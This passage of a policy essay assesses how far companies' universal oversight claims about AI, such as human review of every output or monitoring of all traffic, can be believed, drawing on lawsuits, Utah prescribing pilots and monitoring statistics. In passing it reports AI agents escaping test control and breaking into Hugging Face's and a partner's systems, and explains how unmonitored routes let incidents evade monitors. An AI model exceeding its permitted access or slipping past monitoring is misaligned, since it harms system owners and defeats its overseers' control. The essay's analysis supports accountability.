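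California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, concerns a statement closer to a universal claim. The Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control "and with constant oversight". It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI's own words amounted to a promise of constant oversight, logs of when staff or software watched the tests could refute it, much as the months without monitoring undermined Uber's claim.

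Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. The gap of at least 54 incidents doesn't by itself make any statement false. The state would have to show that OpenAI presented the 27 as the full count, or that leaving out the others made its statements misleading. A court would also need to know whether both figures use the same definition of an incident.

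OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. It said then that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the incident hadn't affected its customers' data. No court has yet decided whether California's allegations are true.

The penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of 54 undisclosed incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $270,000. If the court instead counted each misleading message that reached the public, the total could be far higher. In a case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million at $1,250 a violation.

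In a separate November suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups asked a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue mainly that the technology is dangerous, so checking a promise about review or monitoring would do little to decide the case.

### Does liability make companies say less?

Punishing false claims may reward companies that make no claims. One example is the FTC's 2015 case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers' phones in stores. Nomi's privacy policy said that people could opt out on its website and at any retailer using its technology. The website option worked, but the FTC alleged that stores offered no way to opt out. Two commissioners dissented, partly because Nomi had offered more choice than the law required, and the case could lead other companies to offer less. ICLE (2017), a law and economics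 research center, objected that the FTC had not shown that the false part of the promise mattered to consumers.

The objection is partly right about AI. Anthropic's dashboard and ledger reveal far more about its vulnerability reports than most companies would publish, but they also make its wording easier to attack. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer "generally" to "every", or no dashboard at all. SB 53 limits how far large developers can avoid publishing, because it requires them to publish a framework. But it also penalizes them for failing to follow it, which gives them a reason to keep its commitments vague.

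In Presto's case, by contrast, liability led to a longer and more useful statement. After learning of the SEC's investigation, the company told investors how many orders needed human help, where the workers were, and what its figures excluded. The Pieces settlement similarly requires definitions or outside evidence, and the company can keep publishing its error rate.

It would also be good for some universal claims to disappear. If every company can say "every output is reviewed" without evidence, the claim doesn't help a hospital choose a product. When unsupported claims become expensive, companies with complete records can still make universal claims, and customers have more reason to believe them. A replacement such as "doctors approved 99.4% of letters, and we are investigating the rest" is less impressive but easier to check and more useful to a hospital.

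The worst outcome would be for companies to replace precise claims with vague ones such as "we take safety seriously". Penalties for false statements can't prevent that on their own, because they apply only to what a company chooses to say. Regulators could make vagueness less tempting by requiring every company to report a few figures, such as the number of outputs, how many a person reviewed and how many exceptions the company found. They could also treat companies that promptly correct their own errors more leniently than those that wait for a subpoena.

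## Which universal promises are credible at scale

Few regulators require such figures yet, so a customer who reads "every output is reviewed" usually has to decide how much to believe it before anyone has audited it. Five tests can help, and most need only public information.

1. *Count.* Can people outside the company count the population? Hospitals know from their bills how many letters the letter company sent. Only OpenAI knows how many answers ChatGPT gave yesterday.
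2. *Gate.* Is release impossible without the treatment? Software that holds every letter until a doctor approves it prevents exceptions. An instruction to approve every letter only forbids them.
3. *Capacity.* Does capacity grow with volume? A company can rent more computers for its screening software in minutes, but hiring more doctors takes months.
4. *Trace.* Does an exception leave evidence that someone else can see? A maintainer keeps the vulnerability report that nobody checked. A test run that nobody monitored may leave its only record on the company's own computers.
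5. *Cost.* Would a false claim cost the company more than it saves? That depends on fines, lost permits and lost customers, and on the chance of getting caught.

Counting how many tests a claim passes would be misleading. If reviewers can't keep up and nothing holds back unreviewed outputs, the claim is false however well it does on the other tests. A gate that blocks unreviewed outputs deserves the most weight, because it works even when nobody is checking compliance. Penalties are weak evidence on their own, since they don't deter exceptions the company doesn't know about.

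### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for a single company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. It has used this power to let AI systems prescribe medicine, with less human review as each pilot goes on. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, Legion Health's renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and Nolla Health's issues new prescriptions for acne creams.

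The schedules below come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the office's fact sheet on Legion, and Nolla's announcement as described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The Doctronic agreement is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025.

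| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every case before release | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians each |
| Physicians review every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Physicians review a sample afterward | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |

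In the first stage, the promise that "a physician approves every prescription" passes all five tests. Pharmacies receive every prescription, and Doctronic must label its renewals as AI-generated, so the state can ask pharmacies how many they received and compare the total with Doctronic's monthly report, which must give the numbers of requests accepted, denied and reviewed. No prescription goes out until a physician approves it. At five minutes each, 250 renewals take about 21 hours to review, so physicians have time to review them all. An auditor can match the pharmacy's copy of a prescription with the physician's approval. A company that breaks its agreement can lose its place in the program.

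The Nolla contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) also lets state-vetted auditors see the company's data but not patients' identities. This protects patients' privacy but makes it harder to match a prescription with the pharmacy's copy, so the state may have to do the matching itself.

The population has been less clear than the table suggests, because "the first 250" has had three meanings. Doctronic's agreement refers to the first 250 patients. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a limit of 250 renewals for each category of medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the original rule as 250 prescriptions in total and confirms that the limit now applies to each medication group, which is stricter. If the groups match the drug classes in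 the agreement, of which there are at least nine, physicians have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the last group can advance.

Accounts of Nolla's pilot also differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second, while Nolla describes two physicians and reviews at least weekly. An auditor should work from the signed protocol.

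Review after the fact is a weaker promise, because the patient may already be using the medicine. Once sampling begins, physicians individually review as few as one in 20 Doctronic renewals. Yet the state's FAQ describes every refill as "signed and approved by a licensed physician", and counts a refill as approved if the AI followed rules physicians wrote for it. That description is true at every stage, but a patient who remembers only the quoted words will think a doctor looked at the request.

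The requirements for advancing are useful, but meeting them can't rule out rare harm. Legion's physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements. With four, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence. Nolla must reach 95% agreement with no serious adverse events. If 500 patients have none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. That may be acceptable evidence for acne creams, where serious harm is already unlikely, but it would be poor evidence for a heart drug.

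Early results from Doctronic were reassuring but limited. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch physicians were still approving every request, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risks at worst. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, adds that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Doctronic supplied much of this evidence itself, and the slides list outside validation of its data as an improvement to the pilot.

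### A gate for software patches

Claude Security scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Each patch "must be reviewed and approved by a human before it can be implemented", according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The word "can" suggests that the software blocks unapproved patches, though the sentence could also describe a rule that customers are supposed to follow. An auditor can find out by trying to apply an unapproved patch to a test project through every route the product offers.

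Customers can do much of the auditing themselves. Most software projects keep a history of every change and who accepted it, so a customer can list the patches and check whether each was approved. The customer also supplies the reviewers. If they fall behind, patches wait for review instead of being accepted without it, but the flaws stay unfixed in the meantime, which gives reviewers a reason to hurry.

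The gate sets almost no standard for the quality of the approval. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify who should approve a patch, how long the review should take, or whether anyone has to run the patched program. An hour's review by a security engineer satisfies the promise, but so does a click from a manager who can't read code. The person who requested the patch could also approve it. A customer might even copy a suggested fix into the code by hand, outside any approval screen.

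Patch reviewers have better incentives than contractors paid by the item, because a bad patch can break their own product. The claim "a person approved every patch" is credible if the software enforces approval, but "a person examined every patch carefully" would need to be tested with the planted faults and second reviews described earlier.

### Safety documents for new models

Anyone can check a promise to publish something. Anthropic promises on its Transparency Hub to publish a system card (a document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) or an addendum to one "with each new model family release". Developers release few enough models to count by hand, and customers can see them on the price list, so anyone can tell when a document is missing. A company could still release a model first and write the document later. But SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish a transparency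 report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, so releasing one without the document can be illegal.

Most disputes are about which models count and when a release takes place. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" that March and published its model card about three weeks later. Critics saw broken promises in both cases, but each company could reply that its promise didn't yet apply. xAI had a weaker defense for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025 and whose model card it published in August.

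Anthropic has similar discretion over what counts as a "family." It could treat an update with a new version number as a new family, as a member of an old one that needs only an addendum, or as too minor to need even that. A company could remove most of this discretion by promising to publish a safety document on or before the first day any customer can use a model under a new name or version number, including in preview.

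A promise is even easier to check when it includes deadlines. Anthropic has also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its 2026 reports appeared in February and on August 14, so the second was at most 13 days late, depending on when in February the first appeared. The next is due by February 14, 2027.

### Software coverage and the last 0.1%

A company can keep a much larger promise when software does the checking than when people do. Anthropic says it uses hash-matching, which compares uploads with the digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, "across all surfaces" of its own services. It also says it is still expanding scanning to new surfaces and products, so "all" may not include newly launched products. The cloud companies that resell Claude do their own screening. Outsiders can't lawfully test the system with real abuse images, but Anthropic could add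 the fingerprint of a harmless picture to the list and let an auditor upload that picture through every product.

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from bespoke or local setups. Admitting a shortfall makes the claim more believable than "all" and gives auditors a figure to test. That coverage would still leave 1,000 items unmonitored out of a million, or a million out of a billion. Auditors also need to know what the company counted, since "traffic" could mean requests, sessions or tokens. A forgotten system, like Anthropic's contractor platforms, would be missing from both the monitored share and the total.

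The leftover items may be riskier than average because they seldom escape monitoring at random. A tool that an employee built alone may be hard to connect to the monitor, and it may lack other safeguards for the same reason. Anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring would also look for such a tool. If unmonitored items are k times as likely to involve an incident as monitored ones, their share of all incidents is

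0.001 × k / (0.001 × k + 0.999)

Their share of *undetected* incidents is higher, because the monitor catches some of the others. The last column shows this share if the monitor catches 90% of the incidents in the traffic it covers.

| Risk of unmonitored items compared with monitored ones | Share of all incidents | Share of undetected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 times | 1% | 9% |
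| 100 times | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 91% |

Incidents can also cluster, as Anthropic's four break-ins did in one partner's test environments. If those environments had produced fewer than 481,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic later searched, a company could have monitored 99.9% of them and missed every break-in. A company that reports a coverage figure should therefore also describe what the figure leaves out.

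### Ranking the claims

The table ranks eight claims by how far a customer should believe them before an audit.

| Claim | Tests it passes | Reason for its rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A physician approves every prescription in the first stage of a Utah pilot | All five | Few cases, records held by pharmacies, and a state that can end the pilot |
| 2. Every new model has a safety document | Count, capacity, trace, cost | Anyone can look, though people dispute which models are new |
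| 3. Only software in a public log can read users' data, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Gate, capacity, trace, cost | The phone enforces it, but users have to trust the attestation system |
| 4. A person approves every patch before anyone applies it | Gate, capacity, and for the customer also count and trace | Credible for the approval, but not for the care taken |
| 5. Software screens every conversation | Capacity, sometimes gate | A forgotten route can bypass both the screening and the log |
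| 6. A person confirms every vulnerability report before the company sends it | Trace, partly count | Recipients can expose exceptions, but reports can go out unchecked |
| 7. The company discloses every serious incident | Cost, sometimes trace | The company has to find the incidents first, and outsiders can't count them |
| 8. A person reads every answer from a popular chatbot | Cost | Nobody could hire enough reviewers |

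The ranking reflects how likely a claim is to be true, not how much good it does. A company that publishes a poor safety document for every model still keeps a promise to publish one for each. Some claims could move up the ranking. For example, "we screen every conversation" would be much more credible if the company's software withheld any answer without a screening result, provided the rule covered every route to the model.

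### Three promises rewritten

A checkable promise states the denominator (the number of items in the population), the coverage, the exceptions, and who may audit it. These rewritten versions use invented figures. The first replaces "Every output is human-reviewed":

> In June our software sent 206,400 letters, not counting appointment reminders. A doctor employed by the hospital approved 205,100 of them (99.4%) before they went out. We have no record of approval for the other 1,300, and we have told the hospitals which letters they are. Any hospital may have an accountant match its bills with our approval records and publish the result.

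The company could make this stronger by adding how many planted errors its doctors caught. The second version replaces "We monitor all conversations":

> From July 1 to September 30, our models took part in 800 million conversations, according to our billing and network records. Software screened 99.97% of them for the kinds of misuse listed below. The other 240,000 came through a test interface, which we connected to the screening software on September 12. Our auditor may send test messages through any route and publish how many the software missed.

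"We disclose all serious incidents" is the hardest of the three to rewrite, because nobody knows how many incidents there were. The company can instead state how much it has searched:

> We publish every case in which one of our models entered a computer system without the owner's permission, including during tests and on contractors' systems. We do this within 30 days of finding the case. We have searched 96% of this year's transcripts and found 14 cases. We have published 12 and are withholding two until the owners repair their systems. Our auditor may read those two, search the remaining transcripts, and tell anyone who asks whether a particular case is among the 14.

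All three companies admit to something a competitor could quote against them, so most companies are unlikely to publish such figures unless their competitors have to as well.

### Reviewing everything or reviewing by risk

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a serious case for universal review in April 2026, when it urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. This objection would apply even if the AI never made a mistake, because a renewal also gives a doctor a chance to reconsider the treatment. If only a 10% sample is reviewed, the other 90% of patients don't get that benefit.

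Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that complex or conflicting cases go to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can ask for one. The state declined to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every refill, according to News From The States. That reason would no longer apply after the first phase. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected in May that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

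Doctronic also limits how many refills patients can get before they must see a clinician, in person or remotely. This addresses the board's concern better than sampling does, because a clinician eventually reassesses every patient who stays on a drug, although the AI handles the refills in between.

The case for reviewing less rests partly on a shortage of clinicians. Utah estimates that up to 500,000 of its residents lack adequate access to mental health care. But the pilots are small enough for clinicians to review every output. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At five minutes each, reviewing 30,000 renewals would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one physician works in a year. A health system could staff that for drugs where a mistake is dangerous, but it couldn't review every answer from a popular chatbot.

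A better argument for risk-based review is that it lets reviewers spend more time on the letters most likely to have faults. Suppose reviewers have ten hours for 1,000 letters, 20 of which have serious faults. If they read everything, they have 36 seconds a letter and might catch 30% of the faults, or six. Instead, software could flag the 100 riskiest letters, and reviewers could spend five minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of 50 others chosen at random. If the flagged letters contain 80% of the faults and careful reviewers catch 80% of the faults in the letters they read, they would find about 13.

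The advantage depends on the software. If q is the share of faults it flags, reviewing by risk catches more when, leaving aside the random sample,

q × (catch rate of careful readers) > (catch rate of hurried readers)

With the rates above, q has to exceed 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. Below that, reading everything hurriedly works better. The company can use the 50 random letters as an elusion sample to estimate q, but it would have to combine many weeks of them because one batch will usually contain no faults.

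Risk-based review also allows universal promises about smaller groups. Doctronic's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner, along with melatonin and allergy pills, and a flat sample of 5–10% treats them alike. It would be better for a physician to approve every apixaban renewal in advance and check a small sample of the allergy pill renewals afterward. A promise that a physician approves every blood thinner renewal is narrower than one covering all renewals, but pharmacies could count the cases, software could hold each one until it is approved, and the company could hire enough physicians to review them all.

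Utah also returns a pilot to 100% physician review after a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event, according to the state's FAQ. A company that has been sampling 10% of its prescriptions would then need ten times as many reviews. Unless it can call on extra physicians at short notice, patients will have to wait or the reviews will get shorter. The state should therefore ask for evidence of that spare capacity before it lets a company start sampling.
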